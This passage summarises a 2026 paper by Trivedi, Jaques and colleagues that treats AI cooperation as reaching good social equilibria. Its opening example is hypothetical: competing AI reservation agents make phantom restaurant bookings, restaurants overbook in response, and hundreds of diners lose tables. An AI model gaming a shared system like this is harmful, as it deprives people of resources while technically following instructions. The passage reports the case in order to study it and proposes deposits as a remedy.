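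In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make equilibrium selection central to their account of safe AI. They define co-operation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. Developers usually train and test AI systems against a world that doesn't react, but after deployment, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt, so a system's performance depends on all of them together. Small details, such as when and how widely a company releases a system, may determine which equilibrium follows, and a bad one may be hard to leave.

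In the opening example, set in San Francisco in 2027, competing AI systems reserve restaurant tables for their users. They learn to make phantom bookings, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get a table, even though restaurants listed as fully booked have empty ones. Every system does what its designers asked, so a system can be aligned with its instructions and still make things worse.

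The definition is less helpful to a single system deciding what to do, since no single system controls the process and people may disagree about which equilibria are good. Trivedi and colleagues direct their proposals mainly at researchers and designers. They want tests in which the other participants adapt, and institutions to be part of the design. The restaurants, for instance, could charge a deposit for each booking. If the deposit were more than a phantom booking was worth, the reservation systems would stop making phantom bookings, and nobody would have to decide which system had caused the problem.
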